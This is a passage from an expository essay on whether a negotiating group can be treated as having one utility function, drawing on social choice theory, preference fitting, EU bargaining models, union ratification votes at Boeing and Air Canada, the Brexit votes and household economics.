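Here x is the outcome and a is the number that describes the member. The functions f and g are the same for everyone, so members can differ only in how much weight, h(a), they give to f. Economists' usual formulas for patience and attitudes to risk do not satisfy this condition.

One of those formulas gives each person a fixed degree of caution, with 0 meaning no concern about risk. Suppose a group has two members with equal weight, one with a caution of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Jackson and Yariv show that the group's caution then depends on the size of the payoff, x:

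caution(x) = (0.2x^(−0.2) + 0.8x^(−0.8)) / (x^(−0.2) + x^(−0.8))

This equals 0.5 when x is 1 but about 0.24 when x is 100. A supplier that measured the group's caution on small contracts would therefore overestimate it on large ones, even though neither member's caution had changed.

The condition is stricter if each member receives a separate share, because everyone then has to value gains at the same constant rate. Departments that divide the gains in cash and value every dollar equally would meet it.

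None of this contradicts Harsanyi's theorem. A weighted sum of the members' utilities still exists, but it often doesn't resemble any member's utility function. A negotiator who gives a group one utility function should therefore be careful about basing its shape on theories of individual behaviour.

### What a fitted utility function recovers

A computer program can fit a utility function to a group's choices whether or not the group has consistent preferences. A common method is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of someone preferring x to y is

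P(x over y) = e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y))

The program looks for the utilities u that make the observed choices most likely. AI developers use this method to train language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when those people disagree and the data do not record who made each choice, the fitted utilities rank the options by *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other options.

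Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof whose central equation they trace to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each option, averaged over all that option's comparisons, equals the option's actual win rate. Raising an option's utility always raises its predicted win rate, so the options with higher utilities must be the ones that actually win more often.

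The result is easy to apply to the buying committee if "no deal" counts as a fourth option. Each cell shows the share of members who prefer the row option to the column option.

| | A | B | C | No deal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2/3 | 1 | – | 1 | 8/3 |
| A | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| B | 1/3 | – | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| No deal | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | – | 1 |

The fitted function ranks A above no deal, although two of the three members would reject A. It also ranks B equal to no deal, although a majority would approve B. The best-fitting model estimates a 60 percent chance that a randomly chosen member prefers A to no deal, but only one of the three does.

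A does well largely because it beats B, which has no bearing on whether the committee would ratify A. Without B in the data, A and no deal would tie. If the supplier had also offered a near copy of B with a slightly different delivery date, A's lead over no deal would double. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a weakness of the standard method. The method also violates Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how members rank those two.

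The fitted function does not recover the average gains either, which put A first, followed by C, no deal and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone. If finance gained 3 from A instead of 12, every comparison in the table would stay the same, but A's average gain would fall from 3 to 0, below C's. They also find that the fitted ranking matches the order of the averages if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably regular random pattern for every option. Finance's unusually large gain from A is the kind of deviation that breaks this assumption.

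The theorem assumes unlimited data in which each comparison comes from a randomly drawn member and every pair of options is equally likely to come up. A supplier might have roughly this kind of data if it surveyed the buyer's employees one at a time, but not if it learned only how the committee voted. The 60 percent estimate therefore does not predict what a supplier would believe from the committee's vote alone.

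If the data instead record which option the majority chose in each pair, Halpern and colleagues explain that the fitted function ranks options by how many pairs they win. C wins three, while A, B and no deal win one each because of the cycle. The function therefore gives those three equal utilities and cannot predict that B will pass and A will fail. The supplier avoids this problem if it has seen only votes between single offers and no deal, because those votes can't form a cycle and one utility function can fit them all. That function may still fail to predict a choice between two offers. For example, the weights that matched the committee's votes on all three offers, with 90 percent on engineering, put B above A, but the committee would choose A over B.

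In practice, a program usually has to calculate an offer's utility from features such as price and length, instead of giving each offer a separate number. This can cause an error much like the one in Kirman's example. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that the fitted function may rank one option above another even though everyone prefers the second. The program uses the same weights for every comparison, so it may get a comparison on which everyone agrees wrong to fit many others better.

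### How often cycles occur

Defenders of unitary models can reply that cycles are rare, and evidence from elections strongly supports this. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. The surveys asked people to rate parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings to work out who would win each head-to-head vote. All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 lacked one, and that cycle disappeared when they adjusted the sample for groups of voters it might have under-represented.

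In *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, Song (2021) examined 1,022 German surveys in which people rated politicians. Of 181,579 sets of three politicians, 206 produced a cycle, or about 0.11 percent. If voters in a large electorate ranked three options at random, cycles would occur about 8.8 percent of the time.

Voters do not rank parties at random. Barbaro and Kurella suggest that one or a few political divisions shape most people's preferences. If a single left-right division makes everyone's preferences single-peaked, Black's median result rules out a cycle in majority preferences.

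But contracts may involve disagreements that elections for parties do not. Suppose the supplier includes 100 hours of free training, and the committee must divide them among its departments by majority vote. Each department cares only about its own hours.

| Proposal | Finance | Engineering | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Third | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Engineering and legal prefer the second proposal to the first, finance and legal prefer the third to the second, and finance and engineering prefer the first to the third. Whatever the division, two departments can gain by taking hours from the third and sharing them, so a majority always prefers some other division. Contracts that combine several issues carry a similar risk. Barbaro and Kurella note that when voters decide several issues at once, theory guarantees a Condorcet winner only if preferences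 have a kind of symmetry that is very unlikely in practice. Low rates of cycles among political parties are therefore weak evidence of how often cycles occur when committees divide benefits or negotiate complicated packages.

Institutional rules may offer more protection against cycles. A yes-or-no vote on a single offer can't produce one, but cycles are possible when the committee can amend an offer or compare several suppliers' bids.

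A higher voting threshold also helps prevent cycles. Suppose a committee of five needs four votes to replace one option with another. Each successful vote leaves out at most one member, so a cycle of three or four options would need at least one member to vote for every change. That member's own preferences would have to form a cycle, which is impossible if they are consistent. The committee can therefore have a cycle only if it is considering at least five options, and it couldn't have one if it required unanimity.

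A committee whose majority preferences form a cycle still usually reaches a decision, because somebody decides which votes to hold and when to stop. If the same chair always does this the same way, the committee may look consistent enough for a supplier to fit one utility function to its decisions. But those decisions partly reflect the chair's agenda, so a new chair could get different results from the same members with the same preferences.

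## How well a single utility function predicts ratification

Researchers have used two kinds of evidence to study how often real groups behave as if they had one utility function. Some have tested models against the compromises that governments eventually reached, while others have recorded which offers a group's members voted down. Simple models look much better when tested against the compromises than against the rejected offers.

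### Forecasting laws in the European Union

The best evidence for simple models comes from the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate over laws that the European Commission proposes. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Thomson, Stokman and colleagues had several teams predict the same decisions with different models. Their data covered 66 proposals and 162 disputed issues. For each issue, experts placed every government, the Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated how much each cared about the issue. If the issue was the size of a subsidy, for example, 0 might be the lowest figure anyone wanted and 100 the highest.

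The simplest serious model in the comparison, the *compromise model*, predicts that the outcome will be a weighted average of the positions:

m = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here xᵢ is an actor's position, and the weight wᵢ is the actor's power multiplied by how much it cares about the issue. This amounts to giving the whole Council one utility function. If each actor's loss grows with the square of its distance from the outcome, the weighted sum of their utilities is highest at m and falls symmetrically on both sides.

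The rival models describe the bargaining in more detail. In the exchange model, pairs of governments trade support, each giving way on the issue it cares about less. In the challenge model, governments press one another to change position through non-binding deals and threats. Procedural models start from the formal rules on who may propose or amend a law and how many votes it needs.

The compromise model was among the most accurate, and the procedural models generally did worse. Achen suggests that the compromise model's average predicts well because it comes close to the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over no deal, when every government thinks failure would be much worse than any likely compromise. *Resolving controversy in the European Union*, by Thomson, retested procedural and bargaining models after the union had grown to 27 countries.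 Other researchers have also found the compromise model hard to outperform. The procedural models may have done badly partly because researchers misjudged what governments would lose without an agreement. With a better estimate of that loss, a procedural model can predict well.

On average, even the best models missed by roughly 20 to 25 points on the 100-point scale. A correct forecast also doesn't show that a model describes the bargaining process accurately. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004) point out in *Bargaining in the European Union* that researchers had until then tested the exchange and challenge models only against final outcomes, although both models describe how individual governments change position.

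A negotiator may have a good forecast of the final compromise and still not know whether an offer will pass. Suppose three governments with equal weights want 20, 40 and 90. Their average is 50, so the single utility function ranks whichever option is closer to 50 higher. Each government votes for a proposal if the proposal is closer to its own position than the existing law is.

| Existing law | Proposal | Forecast from the average | Majority vote |
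|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | passes | passes, 2 to 1 |
| 0 | 85 | passes | fails, 1 to 2 |
| 45 | 50 | passes | fails, 1 to 2 |

In the last row, the proposal is exactly the average, but it still fails because two of the three governments prefer the existing law. If the governments bargained for a year and settled on 50, perhaps by trading favours on other issues, the compromise model would have predicted the settlement exactly, despite being wrong about the vote.

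The European tests could not easily detect this error. They scored the models on issues that had reached a decision, and the government chairing the Council usually waits to call a vote until it expects to win. The data also gave each government one position, so they show that an average of governments can predict what the Council does, but not whether one position describes a government well. A supplier could reasonably use the same method to guess the contract length a buying committee will settle on after months of talks, but would need to know more to decide whether to make a particular offer on a given day.

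### How often union members refuse a deal

Union votes are a more direct test, because members accept or reject a particular offer. In 1947 many people in the United States believed that union members were more reasonable than their leaders, and Congress told federal mediators to encourage secret ballots on employers' last offers. Twenty years later the mediators worried that members were less reasonable than their leaders. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service had begun to count rejected settlements a few years earlier, and its director, Simkin (1967), reported 1,937 cases over two years in *Refusals to Ratify Contracts*. In most of these cases, the union's own leaders had negotiated the settlement that members voted down.

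Simkin's count covers only the most difficult negotiations, those in which a mediator attended the talks. The share of these cases with at least one rejection rose every year, from 8.7 percent in fiscal 1964 to 14.2 percent in fiscal 1967, when members voted down a settlement in 1,019 of 7,193 cases. The service assigned mediators to another 12,000 to 14,000 cases a year in which they did not need to attend the talks, and it had no count of rejections in those. If none of them had a rejection, the share for 1967 would fall to about 5 percent. Simkin was certain that the rate for all contracts was far below the rate in the difficult cases. He also thought his totals might be as much as 5 percent too high, because some of the "settlements" were company offers that the union's negotiators had never really accepted.

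A forecaster who knew nothing about a union and always predicted ratification would have been right in 91 percent of the difficult cases in 1964 and 86 percent in 1967. Any model of ratification has to beat this base rate. If a unitary model predicts nine votes out of ten correctly, its success may have nothing to do with its assumptions about the members. Most deals pass partly because leaders try not to submit deals that members will reject.

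Simkin asked the mediators why members had voted no in about 1,520 cases, and they could give several reasons for each. The most common reason was that workers compared the deal with agreements reached elsewhere (425 cases), followed by politics within the union (310) and the dissatisfaction of skilled workers (307). In 286 cases the union's leaders had misunderstood what the members felt, so an employer who relied on them would have been misled.

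The outcomes after rejection are harder for a unitary model to explain. Simkin had information on the final terms in 1,543 cases. In 209 of them, or 14 percent, members later accepted the same deal they had refused. No fixed utility function can rank the same contract below no deal and later above it, so something besides the contract must have changed, such as what members knew, who turned up to vote or how long they thought they could hold out. In another 300 cases, members accepted a package that the negotiators had rearranged at no extra cost to the employer. This is consistent with members caring about how the money was divided as well as the total, although a single person can also prefer a longer holiday to a higher wage. In 53 percent of the cases, the employer had to add at least one cent an hour per year.

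Mediators also thought the voting method was an important factor in 197 rejections, where people voted by voice or by standing and a secret ballot might have produced a yes. Simkin admitted that nobody could prove this, and that in other cases a secret ballot might have turned a yes into a no.

An employer who overestimates the chance that members will reject a settlement may make rejection more likely. Simkin reports that some employers held money back because they expected members to reject the first settlement, and that some union leaders became reluctant to settle at all. He believed these fears had caused unnecessary strikes.

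Union members may be rejecting more tentative agreements than they did a few years ago. MooseJawToday's *Unionized workers rejecting more deals as fight for wage gains presses on* (2024) quotes Canadian experts who think so, although the Canadian government keeps no data on these votes. Jacobin's *What to Do When Your Union Contract Is Voted Down* (2026) describes a December 2022 meeting at MIT where executives of long-unionized companies complained that members kept refusing tentative agreements. In May 2026, workers at the car parts maker Nexteer rejected a third agreement in a row by 55 to 45 percent, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *After third contract rejection, Nexteer workers denounce UAW-management collusion* (2026), which is strongly hostile to the union's leadership. These reports are a poor guide to the rejection rate because contracts that pass without controversy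 seldom make the news.

### Three votes at Boeing

Under an unusual ratification rule, the machinists who build Boeing's aircraft vote on the contract and, separately, on whether to strike. AJOT's *Union rules set high bar to Boeing U.S. worker strike* explains that a majority can accept an offer, but rejecting it takes a majority against the contract and two-thirds in favour of a strike. If the strike vote falls short, the offer takes effect. This happened in 2002, when 62 percent voted against Boeing's contract but only 61 percent voted to strike. PLANSPONSOR's *Boeing Workers Say "No" to Contract* reports that the terms then applied to 25,000 workers.

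In September 2024 the union's leaders agreed with Boeing on a 25 percent raise over four years and unanimously recommended the deal. Sinclair and Hamilton quote an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies who concluded from the recommendation that members were unlikely to reject it, but they were more doubtful themselves because hundreds of members had criticized the deal on the union's Facebook page. One of their labour sources expected members to reject the deal but fall short of the votes needed to strike.

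The union's district president, Jon Holden, forecast the vote better than the analyst did. He told members he recommended the offer because he could not guarantee that a strike would win more, but The Air Current reports that he told a newspaper he expected them to reject it. The analyst had mistaken his advice to members for a prediction. *Boeing machinists vote to strike after 95% reject contract* (Koenig and Valdes, 2024) reports that about 95 percent rejected the contract on 12 September. About 96 percent voted to strike.

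After the union's involuntary defection, Boeing increased its offer to a 30 percent raise, which the union did not put to a vote. In October Boeing offered 35 percent (Zahn, Moore and Ali, *Boeing strike to continue after workers reject new contract*, 2024). This time the negotiating committee made no recommendation, according to a union statement in the North Platte Post's *Boeing workers reject new labor contract, extending strike* (2024), and 64 percent voted against the offer.

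The third vote ended the strike after 53 days. The contract included a 38 percent raise and a $12,000 signing bonus, and more than 26,000 of the 33,000 machinists voted (The Stand, *Machinists ratify contract, end strike*, 2024). The leaders backed the deal (OPB, *Boeing machinists approve contract, bringing an end to a bruising seven-week strike*, 2024). Boeing still refused the strikers' demand to restore the company pension plan (PBS, *Boeing factory strike ends as union workers vote to accept contract*, 2024).

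| Vote in 2024 | Raise over four years | Union leaders' position | Members in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | 25% | Recommended | about 5% | Rejected |
| 23 October | 35% | No recommendation | 36% | Rejected |
| 4 November | 38% | Recommended | 59% | Accepted |

Boeing union leaders recommended both the first offer and the last, but members rejected the first and accepted the last. A model that treated the leaders' preferences as the union's would have been badly wrong about the September vote. After the second vote, Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Workers’ Deal Rejection Banks on Longshot Pension Return* suggested that a split might be opening between the workers and leaders who thought the old pensions were gone for good.

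The three votes are weaker evidence against unitary models in general. One utility function fits all of them if the union's reservation value was between a 35 and a 38 percent raise. In September, Boeing had no vote from which to work this out. It could have surveyed the workforce or read the angry comments, but it probably could not have found a precise threshold.

The threshold may also have moved during the strike. Raising the offer from 25 to 35 percent won over 31 percent of the voters, and raising it to 38 percent won over another 23 percent. Many members may simply have had reservation values between 35 and 38 percent, and the final offer also included a larger bonus. But by then the members had gone seven weeks without their normal pay, and their leaders were recommending the deal again. In *Boeing Machinists End 53-Day Strike with 38 Percent Raise* (2024), a striker who voted no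 told Labor Notes that there was now "a lot of intimidation" from the chief executive. A model fitted in September to the members' preferences over contracts would have missed these changes, even if it had described every member correctly.

### A vote with nothing to lose

A year later, flight attendants at Air Canada rejected a wage offer by 99.1 percent, on a turnout of 94.6 percent. According to CUPE's *Air Canada flight attendants reject Air Canada's wage offer*, the offer would have given a 12 percent raise in the first year to attendants at Rouge, the airline's low-cost subsidiary, and to those with up to five years' service at the main airline. More senior attendants would have received 8 percent, and everyone would have received smaller raises in the next three years.

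The consequences of a rejection explain much of the result. The attendants went on strike in August 2025, and the government almost immediately ordered them back to work and sent the dispute to arbitration. They stayed out until the union and the airline signed a settlement on 19 August. The Maple's *Air Canada Flight Attendants Overwhelmingly Reject Wage Proposal* explains that the settlement locked in new pay for work on the ground and everything else except wages. Members voted only on the wage offer, and if they rejected it, an arbitrator would set their wages.

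Members could safely assume that the arbitrator would not award less than the airline had offered. A member who saw a one in ten chance of a better award, and no chance of a worse one, had good reason to vote no even if the offer seemed fair. The Maple adds that some members may also have been protesting how the strike ended.

The bet proved correct when the arbitrator ruled in February 2026. CTV News' *Arbitrator settles flight attendant wages at Air Canada* reports that attendants at the main airline got the wage rates they had rejected, while the first-year raise at Rouge went up. It rose from 12 to 13 percent, according to the Air Canada Component of CUPE's *Bargaining Committee Update* (2026).

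It is unclear whether members overruled their leaders in this vote, because Air Canada calls the August deal a tentative agreement, while the union says the arbitrator found that the two sides had never reached one on wages. The attendants were not divided either. An outsider who treated them as one person and asked what that person stood to lose by refusing would have predicted the vote correctly, whereas one with a detailed model of every faction would have got it wrong if the model assumed that a no vote meant going back on strike.

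### Parliament and the Brexit agreement

The House of Commons was much more divided over Britain's departure from the European Union. In November 2018 the prime minister, Theresa May, reached a withdrawal agreement with the EU that needed the Commons' approval. Her Conservative Party had no majority and depended on ten members of Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party (DUP). The DUP members opposed the agreement's "backstop", which was meant to keep the Irish border open by holding the United Kingdom in a customs arrangement with the EU until the two sides found another solution.

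| Vote in 2019 | For | Against | Margin of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 202 | 432 | 230 |
| 12 March | 242 | 391 | 149 |
| 29 March | 286 | 344 | 58 |

Some of May's opponents wanted closer ties with the EU or a second referendum, while others wanted a cleaner break. The agreement lay between these positions, so a model that averaged them would have rated it highly.

A simplified example shows how May's deal could still lose. On a scale where staying in the EU is 0 and leaving without an agreement is 100, the deal is at 60. One large group of MPs wants 20 and expects a defeat for the deal to lead to 30. Another wants 90 and expects a defeat to lead to 100. Each group expects rejection to bring it closer to its goal, so both vote no, although at least one must be wrong about what will follow. As the deadline for leaving approached, some who wanted a clean break began to fear that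 Britain might not leave at all. The number of Conservatives voting against the deal fell from 118 in January to 34 in the third vote.

The EU could not learn much from what the Commons said it wanted. On 29 January the Commons voted 317 to 301 to replace the backstop with unspecified "alternative arrangements". In March members took control of the agenda and held *indicative votes*, which had no legal force, to find out whether any other plan had majority support. They could vote for as many options as they liked. None of the eight options won a majority on 27 March, and neither did any of the four on 1 April. A customs union with the EU came closest, losing by 273 to 276. Leaving without a deal had lost by 160 to 400 in the first round.

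These results do not show a voting cycle, though they are sometimes taken as proof that the Commons had no coherent preference. If three equal groups each have a different favourite and vote only for that, every option fails by two to one, even if one option would beat each of the others head-to-head. The Commons never held those head-to-head votes. Either way, the EU had no alternative that it could offer with confidence that it would pass.

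The deadlock ended after both the agreement and the people voting on it had changed. Boris Johnson replaced May in July 2019 and negotiated a new agreement, which removed the backstop and kept Northern Ireland under some EU rules. In October he introduced a bill to enact it. The old Commons approved the bill in principle by 329 to 299 but rejected his timetable for passing it. Johnson won a majority of 80 seats in the December election. The new Commons approved the bill in principle by 358 to 234 that month, and Britain left on 31 January 2020.

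It is hard to credit the election alone with ratification, because the old members had already given Johnson's version a majority at its first test in October. But they could still have amended it, and the election removed most of that risk. The election would also have made any model of the old Commons obsolete, even a careful list of the deals its members would ratify, because the EU had to work out what a different group of people would accept.

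### Individuals, united teams and divided teams

The psychologist Gary Bornstein studied whether groups bargain and compete as individuals do. He distinguished united teams, whose members make one joint decision and share its results, from teams whose members each decide for themselves and may have reason to let the others down. A single utility function naturally describes a united team, but it is doubtful whether it can describe the other kind.

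In 1998 Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv compared individuals with united teams of three in the *ultimatum game*. One side proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The teams talked face to face before deciding. They offered less than individuals did and were willing to accept less. In 2004 Bornstein, Tamar Kugler and Anthony Ziegelmeyer found a similar difference in a game where two sides take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pile of money. Taking it ends the game, and teams of three did so sooner than individuals.

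So even a united team may need a different utility function from an individual in the same position. A negotiator who learned the smallest acceptable offer by dealing with individuals would tend to offer a team more than necessary.

A single utility function can also mispredict what a team will do when its members choose separately. Suppose each of three members can give up 5 units to earn 3 units for everyone on the team, including themselves. Each contribution gains the team 9 units and uses up 5, so a single utility function for the team predicts that everyone will contribute. But each contributor loses 2 units, so purely selfish members would contribute nothing.

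Bornstein's experiments with such teams produced results between these two predictions. In 1994 he and Meyrav Ben-Yossef gave people the same kind of choice with and without a rival team. The individual payoffs were equivalent, yet people contributed almost twice as often when there was a rival. Two years later, Bornstein, Eyal Winter and Harel Goren had people play 40 rounds. The competing teams again contributed more at first, but contributions fell and the difference disappeared.

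A unitary model fitted to the early rounds of that experiment would have overestimated how united a competing team would later be. A supplier could make the same error if it meets a buyer's departments while they are still united against it. But Bornstein's teams did not vote on offers, and their members disagreed about who should bear a cost, whereas finance and legal may disagree about whether a contract is worth signing. His results apply mainly after ratification, when a deal needs cooperation from people who would each rather leave the work to someone else.

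### Votes that would tell the models apart

A single utility function should predict ratification well when the same people decide under the same rule and a new offer differs from earlier ones mainly in how generous it is to all of them. The function also has to reflect what the group expects to happen if it refuses, which can change during a dispute. It is more likely to fail when a new term helps some members and hurts others, or when several factions each hope that rejecting an offer will lead to a different, better deal.

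Testing this properly would require a record of offers, written down before anyone knew the result. It would have to include offers that failed and preferably those that representatives refused to put to a vote. Researchers could then compare four ways of forecasting what happens to each offer: assuming it will pass because most do, assuming members will follow their leaders, applying a utility function fitted to earlier votes, and predicting the pivotal member's choice.

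Comparing a unitary model with a model of the ratification rule would take a large number of votes, because their forecasts will usually agree. Suppose they make the same forecast for 280 votes out of 300. Only the other 20 can show which model is more accurate. If the ratification model is right in 15 of those and the unitary model in 5, their overall accuracy will differ by little more than 3 percentage points, although the ratification model was right three times as often where their forecasts differed.

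Separate results for groups within the membership would help more than another overall percentage. In November 2022 the two largest American rail unions announced their votes on a proposed national contract. Michigan Public (2022) reports that the engineers' union ratified it with 53.5 percent, while the other union, SMART-TD, rejected it with 50.87 percent voting no. People's World's *Members of largest rail unions split on ratifying proposed deal* attributes the narrow rejection to SMART-TD's train crews and reports that its yardmasters, who voted separately, ratified the deal with 62.48 percent. An employer could compare these results with what the contract offered each group. To forecast such a vote, it would need similar information during the talks, when the union has good reason to keep its divisions private.

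## Whether an outsider can learn how the other side is divided

Some groups advertise their divisions, and a few invent them, because a negotiator who can point to stubborn colleagues may get better terms. A supplier that wants a more detailed model of the buyer therefore has to learn about its members partly from people who gain by misleading the supplier.

### Tied hands

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* how a negotiator can benefit from having less freedom. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, because the seller expects him to say it. But suppose the buyer acts for a board of directors that has authorized $16,000 "but not a cent more", and the directors cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this and would rather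 take $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets the house for $16,000.

The same reasoning applies to unions. Officials who want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60 may tell members that the company can afford $2 and that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. The officials then really cannot settle for $1.60, because the members would strike or replace them. An employer who surveyed the members would measure their opposition accurately but would not learn that the union's leaders had stirred it up.

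Schelling also described how the tactic can fail. The other side has to see the constraint and believe it. If the seller has already bound himself to a minimum of $19,000, there is no sale. The seller may also be able to bargain with whoever imposed the limit, so a supplier facing a difficult board has reason to ask to meet the board.

A false claim about a board can work just as well as a true one if the supplier believes it. Suppose software is worth $120,000 to a buyer and costs the supplier $60,000 to provide, and the two would normally settle halfway, at $90,000. The buyer's purchasing manager says her board will reject any price above $80,000. If the supplier believes her and sells at that price, the buyer saves $10,000. As in Kibris's model, the claim may be uninformative, because buyers without such a board have the same reason to make it. The supplier then has to rely on what it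 knows about how common such boards are.

| Buyers with a real limit of 80 | Profit from selling at 80 | Expected profit from insisting on 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 20 | 24 |
| 1 in 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 in 2 | 20 | 15 |

The table assumes that a bluffing buyer gives in if the supplier insists. If half the buyers' claims about their boards are true, the supplier does better to accept 80, and the bluffers get the discount too. If only one in five is true, the supplier does better to insist on 90, and the false claims hurt honest buyers, who lose a deal at 80 that would have suited both sides.

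An honest buyer can try to prove its claim. Schelling notes that it is easier to prove something true than something false, since a person telling the truth can open audited books. A purchasing manager could show the supplier the board resolution that sets the limit, and if honest buyers can do this easily, the supplier has reason to doubt those who refuse. But a board that expects to be asked can pass a real resolution the week before the talks. The supplier would then be right to believe that the limit exists, but would still get a worse deal because of the buyer's tactic.

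### When a constraint helps

Buyers have less reason to invent opposition if real opposition seldom improves their terms. Putnam suggested that a small win-set can be an advantage, but Humphreys points out that it may rule out good deals as well as bad ones. In the example, a board limit of 80 saves the buyer money, but with a limit of 55 the buyer loses the contract because the supplier cannot sell below 60.

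Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, reach a similar result for governments. In their model, an executive can use a protectionist legislature to win concessions from abroad only if the legislature is not too protectionist. They then add an election, which leaves the executive unsure what the legislature will accept. Under that uncertainty, greater division between the executive and the legislature makes ratification more likely to fail and weakens the executive's influence over the foreign country. The purchasing manager could have the same trouble if she believed her board's limit was 80 when it was really 70.

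Both sides may have boards that constrain their negotiators. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) finds that a tightly constrained negotiator does better than she would if neither side were constrained, provided that the other side's constraint is low or moderate. With incomplete information, she can do worse instead, and in one equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by changing alone) a delay leaves both sides worse off than if neither were constrained. The source of the constraint also matters. *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining* (Tarar 2005) gives a nationally elected president as an example of an executive who benefits from being constrained.

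A negotiator with interests of her own may gain or lose from tighter constraints. Mo (1994), in *The Logic of Two-Level Games with Endogenous Domestic Coalitions*, shows that the result depends on how she and her constituents share power. According to Humphreys, constituents in this model can reject a deal because they hope to make the next proposal themselves. If they would demand a lot from the foreign country, that country has less to gain by waiting, which helps the domestic negotiator making the current offer.

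If constraints can help, a negotiator may choose to create one. In *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, Mo (1995) examines when she would give someone else a veto over the deal. She will refuse if the foreign country is unsure of her preferences and that person's preferences are too far from her own, but she will accept a surprisingly wide range of people. She does so partly because granting a veto gives the foreign country information about her. Likewise, a supplier could learn something about a purchasing manager who sends a contract to the legal department when she could have signed it herself.

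In Humphreys's model of ratifiers who can hold out for a later offer, the need for ratification helps negotiators more consistently than in the other models. The exceptions are extreme cases in which negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide. In his model, a negotiator benefits when her side is united on issues where the two negotiators agree and divided on issues where they disagree. An outsider would need to know which issues divide the other side, as well as how deeply.

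### The European evidence

Some governments seem to gain from pressure at home. In 1999 ministers in the Council of the European Union were deciding whether to allow vegetable fats other than cocoa butter in chocolate. Belgium, France and the Netherlands objected, and chocolate makers and other interest groups in Belgium and France lobbied hard against the change. Bailer and Schneider (2006) report in *Nash versus Schelling* that Belgium and France postponed the directive for many years. Their success was partial, because the final law allowed up to six of these fats, though only from developing countries.

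Bailer and Schneider then tested whether Schelling's argument helps to forecast European decisions more generally. They added domestic constraints to a standard model of bargaining among many governments, but this did not improve its forecasts much. The best constrained version included both institutions and ideology. Versions that measured constraints by ideology alone, or by whether governments made threats, were rather inaccurate.

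The weak result for threats is a reason for caution in estimating internal opposition from what a negotiator claims about it. Many threats may be bluffs, but the result could also arise because governments threaten mainly on issues where they expect to lose. *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, by Schneider, Finke and Bailer, later compared models on 66 European decisions and found that the best one took into account how much each actor cared about the issue. For routine decisions, an outsider may learn more by finding out what the other side cares about than who could block a deal.

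Constraints seem to matter more in other kinds of talks. Koenig and Slapin (2004) studied the negotiations over the Treaty of Amsterdam, which amended the European Union's founding treaties. They found that moderately divided countries with a hawkish parliament did best, while highly divided governments did poorly. Meunier and her co-authors attribute the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the bargaining power that its unusual institutions give its negotiators.

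Governments that pass laws together every week may also have less reason to claim that their hands are tied. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, in *Evidence with insight*, argue that these governments make concessions because each expects to need the others' help later, and that implicit threats probably explain few of their decisions. A supplier might therefore expect a regular customer to make fewer false claims about what its board will accept than a firm it will deal with only once would.

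### What a couple's purchases reveal

If statements are unreliable, the supplier can look at behaviour. Economists who study families have tried this, because they can see what a couple buys but usually not how the couple decides.

They compare two kinds of model. The unitary model treats the couple as one shopper with one budget. The *collective model* gives each partner a utility function and assumes that the couple's decisions are efficient, meaning that no other use of the money would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. One way to write it is that the couple chooses its purchases x to make this sum as large as possible:

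μU₁(x) + (1 − μ)U₂(x)

Here U₁ and U₂ are the partners' utility functions, and μ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the first partner's influence. If μ never changes, the sum is a single utility function, so the couple will pass every test of the unitary model, however much the partners disagree. An outsider can detect their division only if μ changes.

Price changes can reveal that a couple does not act on a single set of preferences. Suppose the price of coffee rises by one cent, a shopper receives just enough extra money to be as well off as before, and an economist records the change in how much tea she buys. The economist then does the same for a one-cent rise in the price of tea and records the change in coffee. For a person with one utility function, the two changes are equal, a property called *Slutsky symmetry*. A couple's purchases can violate this property if, for example,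 a higher coffee price gives more influence to the partner who likes tea. The couple then buys extra tea for that reason, and a rise in the price of tea need not have a matching effect on coffee.

Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori worked out in 1998 what form such violations should take. If S is the table of all these price effects, then for a couple

S = M + uvᵀ

M is a table that obeys the symmetry rule. The list u records how purchases change when influence shifts, and the list v records how much a change in each price shifts influence. The last term multiplies every entry in u by every entry in v. Because influence moves between only two people, one such term must account for every violation of symmetry. The test needs at least five goods, because with fewer the formula can fit any violation.

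Browning and Chiappori applied both tests to surveys of Canadian households. Purchases by people living alone were consistent with symmetry. Couples' purchases were not, but they were consistent with the collective formula. This is good evidence that one utility function can fail to describe a group as small as two. It is weaker evidence for the collective model, which is more flexible and so harder to reject.

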